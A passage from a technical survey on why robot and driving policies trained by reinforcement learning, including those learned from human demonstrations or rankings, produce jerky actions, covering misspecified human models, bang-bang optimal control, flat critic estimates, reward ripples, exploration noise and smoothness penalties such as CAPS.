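The jerk figures assume that the car responds instantly, so a real car would feel somewhat smoother. Even so, the independent errors alone produce several times the 0.97 m/s³ peak jerk of the minimum-jerk lane change described earlier.

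All three drivers make errors of the same size. If we shuffled the order of each driver's errors, we could not tell the drivers apart. A model that treats every step separately therefore can't learn that a real driver's errors persist.

This depends on what the state contains. If it includes the previous steering angle and the reward penalises changes in angle, $a^*$ stays close to the previous angle and the errors can persist. The same happens if the action is a small change to the steering angle rather than the angle itself. One extra input makes a large difference here, as it did for the two drives that contained the same speeds and commands in a different order.

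### From independent errors to jerky policies

The argument that per-timestep optimality causes jerky policies goes like this:

1. A person's steering errors persist from one step to the next.
2. The learning method assumes that they are independent, given the state.
3. The learned policy therefore makes errors of about the right size, but without the persistence.
4. The car draws a fresh action from this policy at every step.
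5. So the car steers much more abruptly than the person it learned from.

There is reasonable evidence that people's errors persist. Laidlaw and Dragan cite psychological research on the consistency of behaviour, and they show that some players of a cooking game repeat the same poor action each time they return to the same state. This is evidence about habits, and small errors of the hand could behave differently. Maximum entropy methods do assume that errors are independent, at least when the state leaves out recent actions.

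The fourth premise is the weak point, because the car doesn't have to draw actions at random. It can take the most likely action in each state, which is $a^*$ for the normal distribution above. This removes all of the sampling noise, so the steering is as smooth as $a^*$ itself. Reinforcement learning also adds random noise during training so that the policy explores, but that noise doesn't come from any assumption about people.

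### When a mistake looks like an intention

The assumption can also distort the learned reward. Suppose a driver drifts to the right, notices half a second later, steers left, and is still steering left when the car is back in the middle of its lane. A method that assumes near-optimal actions can treat this as random error, which means a lower $\beta$, or it can fit a reward under which steering left from the middle was worth doing. If it changes the reward, a policy with no reaction delay may learn to swerve across the lane because the reward favors it. Taking the most likely action wouldn't prevent this, since the swerve would then be the most likely action.

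In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had ten people play a lunar landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown part of the reward was the location of the landing pad, so a method that assumed the players were near-optimal would similarly tend to infer the wrong location.

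Mistaking human errors for near-optimal actions can make a policy sluggish rather than jerky. A driver whose hand keeps erring to the left drifts to the left side of the lane and is still erring left there, so the recordings show unusually weak corrections back to the right. A policy that imitated them would also be slow to return to the center.

Hyperbolic discounting may also cause hesitation. Skalse and Abate point out that people seem to discount the future this way, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ instead of $\gamma^t$. Take $k = 1$ and a lane change with a reward of $-1$ for starting, $-16$ at the next step for squeezing into the gap, and $30$ at the step after that for reaching the clear road. At the start the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the driver begins. One step later the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the driver gives up. (Skalse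 and Abate use the same numbers to describe someone who buys a gym membership and never goes.) Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount non-exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Their proof doesn't establish whether drivers discount hyperbolically over a few seconds.

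Some methods allow for imperfect people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates how far each demonstrator's idea of the reward is from the true one and how precisely that person picks actions. The method can then rely more on a steady driver than on a clumsy one. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting $\beta$ vary between states, which would allow for a driver who is less reliable at unfamiliar junctions, but did not run the main experiments. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) considers people who are still learning the task. Treating their behaviour as fixed made the inferred reward worse, and modelling them as learners corrected most of the problem, even when the details of the learning model were wrong.

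### What a judge compares

None of this applies to T-REX, which doesn't assume that anyone drove well. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, more generally, people who give comparisons don't need to perform the task near-optimally. Earlier methods for learning from bad demonstrations needed more human input. Brown and colleagues describe one that required a person to label the failures and sort them into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. If a T-REX policy steers jerkily, the cause has to be something else, such as a reward that doesn't account for changes in command or the training that maximises it.

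Optimality becomes part of the model again if the judge is assumed to compare regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed this model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* because comparing returns can lead to odd preferences between short segments. One of their examples has two segments. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the return, so a judge who compares returns would prefer the segment with the car that is about to hit the wall.

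With deterministic dynamics, the terms in the middle of the regret formula cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(G(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

If a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5, the two segments work out as follows.

| Segment | Return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

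Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons that 50 people made between short routes in a delivery game. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. People evidently took some account of where a route left the van, but neither model predicted their answers well. Both models led to near-optimal policies when there were plenty of comparisons, but regret did so more often when there were fewer.

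The regret model also helps determine the overall level of the reward, which comparisons of equal-length returns can't do. If adding a constant to the reward at every step changes which actions are optimal, regret changes too. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, which return-based comparisons don't always do.

In exchange for not requiring people to drive optimally, the model assumes that judges can recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game to make bad moves easy to spot and the best moves hard to find, so the game did not favour their model in this respect.

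For complete lane changes, the choice between the two preference models hardly matters. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the models agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the dynamics are deterministic. They differ for segments, which T-REX mostly trains on. The same paper also considers the case where people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare returns. The network then learns $Q^* - V^*$ and treats it as the reward. In principle this is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy still gets the highest total by acting optimally.

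Switching from return to regret doesn't help a model detect jerky commands, though, because both are sums over states and actions. Two drives that contain the same states and actions in a different order still get the same score.

Another approach is to train the judges to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to work out either the return or the regret of each route, and their answers moved towards the model they had learned. In a new game, the training in return carried over but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while also learning a new game was too tiring. Closer agreement with the model didn't always help. In the original game, the answers of people trained to use return produced comparatively poor reward functions.

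### How much harm a wrong model does

Since every model of people is wrong to some extent, defenders of near-optimality can reply that what matters is the size of the damage. Hong and colleagues looked for a limit on it. They measured the error in the model of people with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Averaged over the states that the person visits, the squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$ then satisfies

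$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{model})\big]$$

so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Without that condition, Hong and colleagues prove the opposite: a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

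Their experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning, and also used the human landing data. In every case, the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model improved.

The formal bounds are much weaker than the experimental results. If a short-sighted person has a discount factor of 0.95 but the model assumes 0.99, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a KL divergence of up to 800 with five actions and rewards no larger than 1. Even a divergence of 1 would be a large disagreement, so this bound is almost uninformative. The researchers also explain that they can't bound how well a policy performs in a new environment, because some environments magnify small differences between rewards.

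Their result also doesn't cover smoothness, because the KL divergence compares the person and the model one action at a time. A driver with persistent steering errors and a model with independent ones can have the same distribution of actions in each state. The divergence is then zero, even though drives sampled from the model have a steering rate more than four times too high. So the defenders may be right that the inferred reward is accurate enough, but the sampled driving can still be far too rough.

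The reply also works only if the model's error is modest. In Laidlaw and Dragan's cooking game, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than random guessing, even though the reward was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

### Habits, similar routes and motor noise

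Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to assume that people choose a policy and stick to it. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy a probability that depends on its expected return $J$:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Each observed action is then evidence about which policy the person has. In one of their examples, a commuter takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance that the longer route is the commuter's habit and a 70% chance that the shorter one is, and assumes that people follow their habits nine days in ten. The predicted chance of the longer route is 34% on the first day and 90% by the fifth. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, it would stay at 34%.

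In practice, a neural network takes in the state and a list of random numbers, and each list gives a different policy. Laidlaw and Dragan trained the network to earn a high return while keeping the policies varied. On recordings of real players in three kitchen layouts, it predicted actions nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other human games, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. Simulated partners trained with it also cooperated better than partners trained with Boltzmann rationality. Laidlaw and Dragan left reward learning to future work.

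This model captures persistence, which doesn't guarantee smoothness. Before the reward is taken into account, actions in neighbouring states are unrelated in the model. A policy could therefore steer left every time in one position and right every time in a position a few centimetres away.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tackle the problem of similar trajectories, which caused the maximum entropy driver above to overtake too often. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many others resemble it:

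$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} \text{similarity}(\tau, \tau')}$$

The similarity depends on chosen features of the trajectories. In an online study, people picked a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. The researchers then showed another group two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% would now go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. Of the 37 people in this group, 41% went left.

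LESS could make driving much smoother by correcting for the many ways to wobble. Suppose a car can follow the ideal line at each of 60 steps or be slightly to the left or right of it, and each deviation lowers the reward by 1. Under maximum entropy, the perfectly smooth drive is the most likely one, but its probability is only about one in 200 trillion because wobbly drives vastly outnumber it. If LESS uses the number of deviations as its feature and treats drives as similar only if they have the same number, the probability of the smooth drive rises to 63%. If none of its features reflects roughness, the smooth drive remains just as unlikely.

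Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Methods of this kind have to compare each demonstration with a random sample of other possible movements. With a single demonstration and a small sample, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model on the laptop task. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They didn't know the participants' true preferences, so they could not check which model was more accurate.

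Models of motor noise still assume that people act as well as they can, but within the limits of their bodies. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) models a person who sees the world imperfectly and whose movements become less precise as the commands to the muscles get larger. The person acts optimally given their belief about the state rather than the true state. The method estimates what the person probably believed at each moment and finds the costs that best explain the movements.

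They tested it on simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs: speed at the end of the reach, acceleration at the end, and effort throughout. The typical error in the estimates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027, compared with 1.766 for a version that ignored the command-dependent noise. If these are natural logarithms, the first error is about 3% and the second is a factor of nearly six. Even a version that was given the average amount of noise had an error of 0.702, or a factor of two. These costs help to determine how gently an arm moves, so the results are fairly direct evidence that modelling the noise wrongly can distort the smoothness of a learned policy. The method also produced convincing simulations of a monkey's recorded reaches, although it only handles linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

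Motor noise can also give people a reason to move gently. If large motor commands are imprecise, a person who only wants to hit the target will avoid them, even without caring about smoothness. A robot with precise motors doesn't need to avoid them, so a reward that correctly describes the person's goals could still lead the robot to move abruptly.

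## How optimising a reward produces abrupt actions

A policy can move roughly even when its reward is correct for what it measures. Sometimes rough motion gets the highest reward. More often it gets almost the same reward as smooth motion, so training does little to favour either.

### Ten metres as fast as possible

Suppose a vehicle has to move 10 metres, starting and ending at rest, and can't accelerate or brake harder than 2 m/s². Its reward is −1 for every 0.1-second time step until it arrives. The fastest way to get there is to accelerate as hard as possible for five metres, then brake as hard as possible for the other five. Each half takes $\sqrt{2 \times 5/2} = 2.24$ seconds, so the trip takes 4.47 seconds.

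For comparison, the vehicle could follow the minimum-jerk curve described earlier. The peak acceleration on that curve is $5.77\,D/T^2$, so keeping it to 2 m/s² requires $T = \sqrt{5.77 \times 10/2} = 5.37$ seconds.

| | Fastest | Minimum jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.47 s | 5.37 s |
| Return | about −45 | about −54 |
| Peak speed | 4.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Peak jerk | 40 m/s³ | 3.9 m/s³ |

The figure of 40 m/s³ comes from the switch in the middle, where the acceleration goes from +2 to −2 m/s² in one time step. The gentle trip scores nine points lower under this reward. A reward model fitted to a ranking in which the earlier arrival always won would also score the gentle trip lower.

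Engineers call a controller that only switches between its limits a *bang-bang* controller. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, tested whether reinforcement learning finds this solution for a simulated cart that has to reach a target and stop there as quickly as possible. The policies were trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions that gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random. They took 31.6 steps on average, compared with 30.3 for the best bang-bang controller, but used 90% or more of the available thrust on only 32% of steps. A policy can therefore give up most of the extreme actions and take only about 4% longer, so it has little incentive to become fully bang-bang.

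Extreme actions are also useless without good timing. When Shamass added a term that pushed the policy's actions towards their limits, 99% of them were extreme, but the policy hardly ever reached the target because it did not switch direction at the right moment.

### Why the best action is often an extreme one

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why this isn't peculiar to races against the clock. Suppose the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1 and affects the motion in proportion to its size, as a force does. At any moment, the part of the future return that depends on the action is then

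$$\lambda a - c(a)$$

where $\lambda$ is the benefit of pushing slightly harder and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action itself. If the action costs nothing, this is a straight line, and a straight line is always highest at one of its ends. The best action is therefore full strength one way or the other, however small $\lambda$ is. (If $\lambda$ is exactly zero, this condition doesn't determine the action.)

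| Cost of the action | $\lambda = -3$ | $\lambda = -0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its size | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its square | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

As $\lambda$ gradually rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the best action jumps from one end of its range to the other if the reward includes no penalty on actions. With the squared penalty, it moves by only a quarter of that range.

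Without T-REX's control penalty, actions would not be penalised and the robots would be in the top row of the table. A squared penalty with a weight of $c$ moves them to the bottom row, where the best action is $\lambda/(2c)$, up to the limit. With $c = 0.05$, even a $\lambda$ of 0.1 makes the best action full strength. The penalty therefore prevents extreme actions only if it is large enough compared with the learned reward.

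The derivation assumes continuous time and predictable dynamics, so Seyde and colleagues also tested trained policies. They replaced the usual policy, which can output any value, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. Across four learning algorithms and a range of simulated bodies, the restricted policies generally did as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies often learned to use extreme actions anyway, especially on a walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. In a pole-balancing task that did penalise actions, the policy swung the pole up with extreme actions and then held it there with actions near zero.

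The simulated bodies tolerate extreme commands because their inertia smooths out the motion and they don't wear out. Penalising actions made them less extreme but could also prevent learning. When rewards were rare and the action penalty was large, the ordinary policies learned to do nothing, because the penalties for exploring outweighed the rewards.

How abruptly a policy acts depends on the training method as well as the reward. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of a trained policy's commands that were within 5% of the limit. For a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one training method and 92.3% with another. For a four-legged robot in the hardest of its mazes, the first method had the higher share, at 61% compared with 36%.

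Commands can also oscillate well inside their limits, which extreme optimal actions can't explain. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) shows a flight controller whose output kept switching back and forth for ten seconds while far from saturation.

### A nearly flat value estimate

SAC and many similar algorithms train two networks together. The *critic* estimates the return $Q(s,a)$, and training shifts the *actor*, which is the policy, towards actions with higher estimated returns. If these estimates are almost equal across a wide range of actions, a tiny change in the state can move the best action a long way.

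Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, work out how far. At the best action $a^*(s)$, the critic's slope with respect to the action is zero:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\big(s, a^*(s)\big) = 0$$

This has to remain true as the state changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $s$ is also zero:

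$$\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\,\frac{da^*}{ds} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{da^*}{ds} = -\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the state affects which way the action should move. The denominator is the curvature, or how sharply the value falls on either side of the best action. When the peak is flat, the denominator is small and the policy is very sensitive to changes in the state.

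For example, let $s$ be the car's measured distance to the right of its ideal line, in metres, and let $a$ be a steering command to the left, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that

$$Q(s,a) = C + sa - \tfrac{1}{2}k a^2$$

The best command is $s/k$. A sensor error of 0.01 moves the command by 0.01 when the curvature $k$ is 1, and by 0.1 when $k$ is 0.1. In the second case, an error that alternates between one centimetre right and one centimetre left swings the command by 0.2 at every step, a tenth of its full range.

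Each of those wrong commands lowers the return by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0005$. Over a 60-step lane change the loss is 0.03, which is hard for the training algorithm to detect among the ordinary differences between drives, although a passenger would notice the steering much sooner.

A flat peak magnifies the critic's errors too. If the critic's slope is wrong by 0.02, the command with the highest estimated value shifts by $0.02/k$, where $k$ is the peak's curvature. When $k = 0.1$, that shift is 0.2. If the error differs between neighbouring states, the actor learns commands that jump from one state to the next, even with perfect sensors. Short time steps probably make this worse. A command that lasts a tenth of a second has little effect on the return, so the true differences between actions can be smaller than the critic's errors.

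Lee and colleagues checked trained critics on six simulated tasks. In five of them, the critic had a properly curved peak in only 14% to 47% of the states the policy visited. The direction in which the critic pushed the action also reversed from one time step to the next 25% of the time for a pendulum and 36% of the time for Ant.

They then added penalties to the critic's training without changing the actor's training rule. On the frequency-weighted score described earlier, where lower is smoother, Hopper improved from 2.7 to 0.95 and the pendulum from 1.6 to 0.35, with similar returns. On a two-legged walker, penalties aimed at the formula's numerator improved the score from 1.99 to 1.50. Also preserving the curvature, the formula's denominator, lowered the score to 1.27 and raised the return from 4,648 to 5,563. This is fairly good evidence that both the numerator and the denominator matter,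 though all of these policies trained on known rewards.

The formula doesn't apply to actions at their limits. Lee and colleagues say that policies of this kind rarely reach those limits, which seems inconsistent with the walkers and the humanoid above. The two problems are related, though. When the reward doesn't penalise actions, the value is nearly linear in the action, so it has no peak between the limits and the best action jumps from one limit to the other.

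### Ripples in a learned reward

The discussion so far also applies to rewards written by hand. A neural network fitted to rankings adds another difficulty, because its output can contain small ripples that hardly affect the total reward for any drive.

Suppose the true reward for lane position is $-x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the network has learned

$$\hat r(x) = -x^2 + 0.01\,\sin(2\pi x/0.1)$$

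The ripple has a height of 0.01 and repeats every 10 centimetres. A 3.5-metre lane change crosses 35 ripples, whose effects on the return largely cancel. If these effects behave like random errors, they change the return over 60 steps by about 0.05. When the better drive's return is higher by 2, a change of that size typically moves the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.881 to 0.886, so training on comparisons of whole drives does almost nothing to remove the ripple. This is a milder case of the ambiguity about per-step rewards discussed earlier.

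The ripple affects the reward's slope much more than its value. Ten centimetres to the right of the centre line, the true reward has a slope of −0.2 per metre, which favours moving back. The ripple's slope reaches $2\pi \times 0.01/0.1 = 0.63$ per metre in either direction, so the combined slope near that point swings between about −0.83 and 0.43. Its sign changes every few centimetres, and the direction it favours reverses each time. A policy that follows these slopes closely can gain a little reward at each step by steering for the nearest crest.

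Whether a policy does this depends on how much the car's position varies randomly during training, because that variation averages the reward over nearby positions. If the position varies by about one centimetre, 82% of the ripple remains after averaging; if it varies by five centimetres, less than 1% remains. Very narrow ripples should therefore do little harm during noisy training. Ripples that are wider than the noise but still narrow enough to cancel out over a drive are more concerning.

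There is some theory on how a steep reward carries over to the policy. Chaudhary (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, extends an earlier result to continuous actions. If the reward has a slope of at most $L_r$, and one time step stretches the distance between two nearby situations by a factor of at most $L_p$, then the slope of the optimal $Q$ is at most

$$\frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_p}$$

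provided that $\gamma L_p$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_p = 1$, that allows $Q$ to be 100 times as steep as the reward. If $L_p$ is 1.02, there is no limit at all. A second theorem shows that the policy is smooth as well, but it assumes that the best action varies smoothly with $Q$. A flat peak is exactly where that assumption fails, so a smooth reward helps without guaranteeing much.

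*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more practical reason to avoid steep local slopes. One family of imitation methods that learn a reward performed poorly unless training limited the reward's slope. This result concerns how well the policies imitated, not how smoothly they moved, and the rewards weren't learned from rankings.

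### Exploration noise

A learning policy has to try actions that it doesn't yet prefer. The usual way is to add an independent random number to each command. If the commands are accelerations sent ten times a second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the noise alone produces a typical jerk of about 14 m/s³.

This shaking explores few sustained manoeuvres because the random accelerations mostly cancel. Ten independent accelerations over one second typically change the speed by only about 0.3 m/s, while a single random acceleration held for the whole second would typically change it by 1 m/s.

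Shaking can damage real hardware. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried independent noise on a tendon-driven robot neck, but had to stop early because the noise would have broken the tendons. They then trained one policy with a filter that smoothed the commands, and another with noise that depended on the robot's state, so that similar states got similar disturbances. After two hours of training each, both policies were equally precise, with errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees, but the one trained with the filter was much more jittery.

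The way a robot explores can therefore affect the smoothness of the finished policy, at least when a filter is involved. The noise may not be the cause, because a filter's output depends on earlier commands and, as Christmann and colleagues point out, filtering can make a policy's raw commands oscillate more.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, ran a much larger test in simulation, with 6,000 training runs on three robot-arm tasks and one robot-hand task. They compared independent "white" noise with "red" noise, which drifts slowly instead of jumping. In a demonstration with an untrained arm, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 25 centimetres with white noise and 61 centimetres with red noise. During training, red noise cut the jerk of the commands to about a third of that with white noise, and the final success rate was the same.

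That result only partly weakens the claim that independent noise harms the finished policy, because López and Cruz measured jerk during exploration and not after deployment, when the noise is off. A policy trained under constant random disturbances might learn to correct them forcefully, and then react just as forcefully to sensor noise after deployment. Their data can't confirm or rule this out.

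The type of noise does affect how well some policies perform. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) tested PPO, which, unlike SAC, has to learn from data collected by its current policy. Pink noise is less persistent than red noise, and PPO performed best on average with noise between pink and white. Pink noise, the recommended default for algorithms like SAC, did significantly worse than the best choice in nine of 16 environments. So there may not be one kind of noise that is both smooth and effective everywhere.

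### Drivers learned from recordings

An early driving study shows several of these causes together. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a policy to imitate drivers recorded on two Californian highways, with 45 minutes of data from each. In this *adversarial* method, a classifier learns to distinguish the policy's actions from human ones, and the policy's reward rises with $D$, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from a human. The reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, so an action rated 50% likely to be human gives a reward of 0.69, and one rated 90% likely gives 2.30.

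Kuefler and colleagues simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each and compared the distributions of several quantities with those in the human recordings. The best adversarial policy, which had a memory of past observations, matched people well on speed, acceleration and the time left before a possible collision, but poorly on turn rate and jerk. It stayed on the road far better than cloned policies and rarely braked hard. On straight stretches of road, where a person would hold the wheel still, it alternated between small left and right turns.

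The policy in the study drew each action at random from a normal distribution ten times a second, which must have added some of the roughness. Random sampling can't easily explain all of it, because a cloned policy with the same kind of network also drew its actions at random and did reasonably well on turn rate and jerk, although it may have learned a narrower distribution.

The learned reward is another suspect. The classifier judged one state and action at a time, and a slight turn to the left looks perfectly human on its own, as does a slight turn to the right. This is the same blindness to order that affected the two drives with identical speeds and commands in an earlier section. The obvious remedy, giving the policy its previous action as an input, backfired here: the policies relied on it too heavily and drove worse. (The gap in jerk may also look larger than it was, because the researchers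 had smoothed the human recordings.)

Kuefler and colleagues suggested adding a hand-written penalty on the oscillations. Working with simulated robots instead of cars, Chaudhary later changed the adversarial method itself by penalising sharp changes in both the learned reward and the policy. The resulting policies earned higher returns than policies trained with the original method, and on four of the five robots they were less sensitive to small changes in the state than the demonstrator was.

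### Telling the causes apart

Learned rewards can't fully explain jerky motion, because policies trained on known rewards oscillate too. In Lee and colleagues' tests of unmodified policies on the two-legged walker, SAC and another algorithm, TD3, trained on the same reward and earned almost the same return, 4,907 and 4,834. Their smoothness scores were 0.75 and 1.99, so TD3's commands were more than twice as rough.

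The policy's inputs can make a similar difference. Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars to follow a lane using the same hand-written reward throughout. A standard algorithm steered jerkily from camera images, even when it was given the car's exact position and angle in the lane. It steered as smoothly as a conventional controller when its inputs were instead predictions of the car's position and angle over several time scales, from the present to about three seconds ahead. Predictions over a single time scale weren't enough to make the steering this smooth.

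With a policy that is already rough, an engineer can run a few checks in a simulator.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most likely action instead of a random draw | The roughness disappears | Exploration noise left switched on |
| Add a small error to one sensor | The command moves a long way | An oversensitive policy, perhaps from a flat value estimate |
| Smooth the commands, replay them and compare returns | The smoothed drive earns more | Training didn't find the best policy |
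| The same | Both drives earn about the same | The reward barely registers smoothness |
| The same | The smoothed drive earns less | The reward favours rough motion |

In the last case, it also helps to show both drives to the people who made the ranking. If they prefer the smoothed one, the reward model has scored the two drives in the wrong order. If they prefer the rough one because it arrives sooner, the reward is right and the policy is driving the way they want. Either result is possible for the 10-metre trip.

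These checks diagnose one policy at a time. Measuring how much roughness a learned reward adds in general would require a controlled comparison that trains the same robot with the same algorithm, once on the true reward and once on a reward fitted to rankings. Chaudhary's experiments come fairly close, although the learned rewards came from adversarial imitation instead of rankings. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, and the imitators used the same underlying algorithm. The table shows how strongly each policy's action responded to small changes in the state.

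| Robot | Trained on the true reward | Trained on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Walker2d | 56.6 | 117.3 |
| Ant | 6.4 | 1.5 |

Learning the reward does not consistently make a policy more sensitive. However, the policies trained by imitation may have copied some of their sensitivity from the demonstrators, and sensitivity is not the same as jerk.

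A further test on Hopper varied the two smoothing penalties independently. Smoothing only the learned reward left the sensitivity at about 70, while a small penalty on the policy reduced it to about 10, almost regardless of how much the reward was smoothed. This suggests that the roughness comes mainly from the policy's training. However, the unsmoothed method had a sensitivity of about 68 in this test but 12.9 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

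The T-REX robot experiments already included both kinds of policy, so comparing the policies' jerk would have answered the question for rankings more directly.

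## Penalties that make the policy itself smooth

In Chaudhary's Hopper test, a small penalty on the policy reduced its sensitivity far more than smoothing the learned reward did. Penalties of this kind, called smoothness regularisation, add a term to the policy's training loss that grows with how much the action changes between successive or similar states. They leave the reward unchanged, so an engineer can add one when training a policy on a frozen reward model without collecting more rankings.

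### CAPS

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that most later ones build on, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). If $J$ is the usual training objective, the policy now maximises

$$J - \lambda_T L_T - \lambda_S L_S$$

$$L_T = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert, \qquad L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t) \rVert$$

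The temporal term $L_T$ compares the policy's actions in two successive states. The spatial term $L_S$ compares its action in a real state with its action in a nearby state $\bar s_t$, which is the real state plus random noise about as large as the expected sensor error.

In the earlier steering example with a flat value estimate, the best command was ten times the car's distance from its ideal line. If the car is 1 cm to the right of the line and then 1 cm to the left, the commands are 0.1 and −0.1, so $L_T$ is 0.2. If the noise shifts the first state to 4 cm to the right, the command there is 0.4, so $L_S$ is 0.3. With the common settings $\lambda_T = 0.1$ and $\lambda_S = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.17. A policy that responds a tenth as strongly has a penalty of 0.017, and its estimated return at the first state is only about 0.0004 lower. Because the two policies have nearly the same estimated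 return, even a modest penalty can determine which one scores higher overall.

Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on a toy problem in which the best action equals the remaining distance to a target. Ordinary policies acted at nearly full strength in one direction or the other and oscillated around the target, while CAPS policies came much closer to the best action. On four simulated tasks with four training algorithms, CAPS lowered the frequency-weighted oscillation score in all 16 combinations. Its effect on return varied. For a pendulum trained with TD3, oscillation fell by 87% and return fell from −153 to −173, but on Ant the average return rose with every algorithm.

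They also flew the policies on a real drone, which had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Oscillation score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not learned | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

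Neuroflight was an earlier learned controller with a reward that its designers had carefully tuned for smooth control. CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight but followed the pilot less accurately. The CAPS policies also had a simpler reward, so these differences may not come entirely from the smoothness penalties. With the spatial term alone, tracking error was nearly three times Neuroflight's, which suggests that strong smoothing can make tracking less accurate.

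### Limits on how steeply a network can respond

CAPS is a rough way of enforcing a *Lipschitz constraint*, which limits how fast a function's output can change:

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert \le K\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

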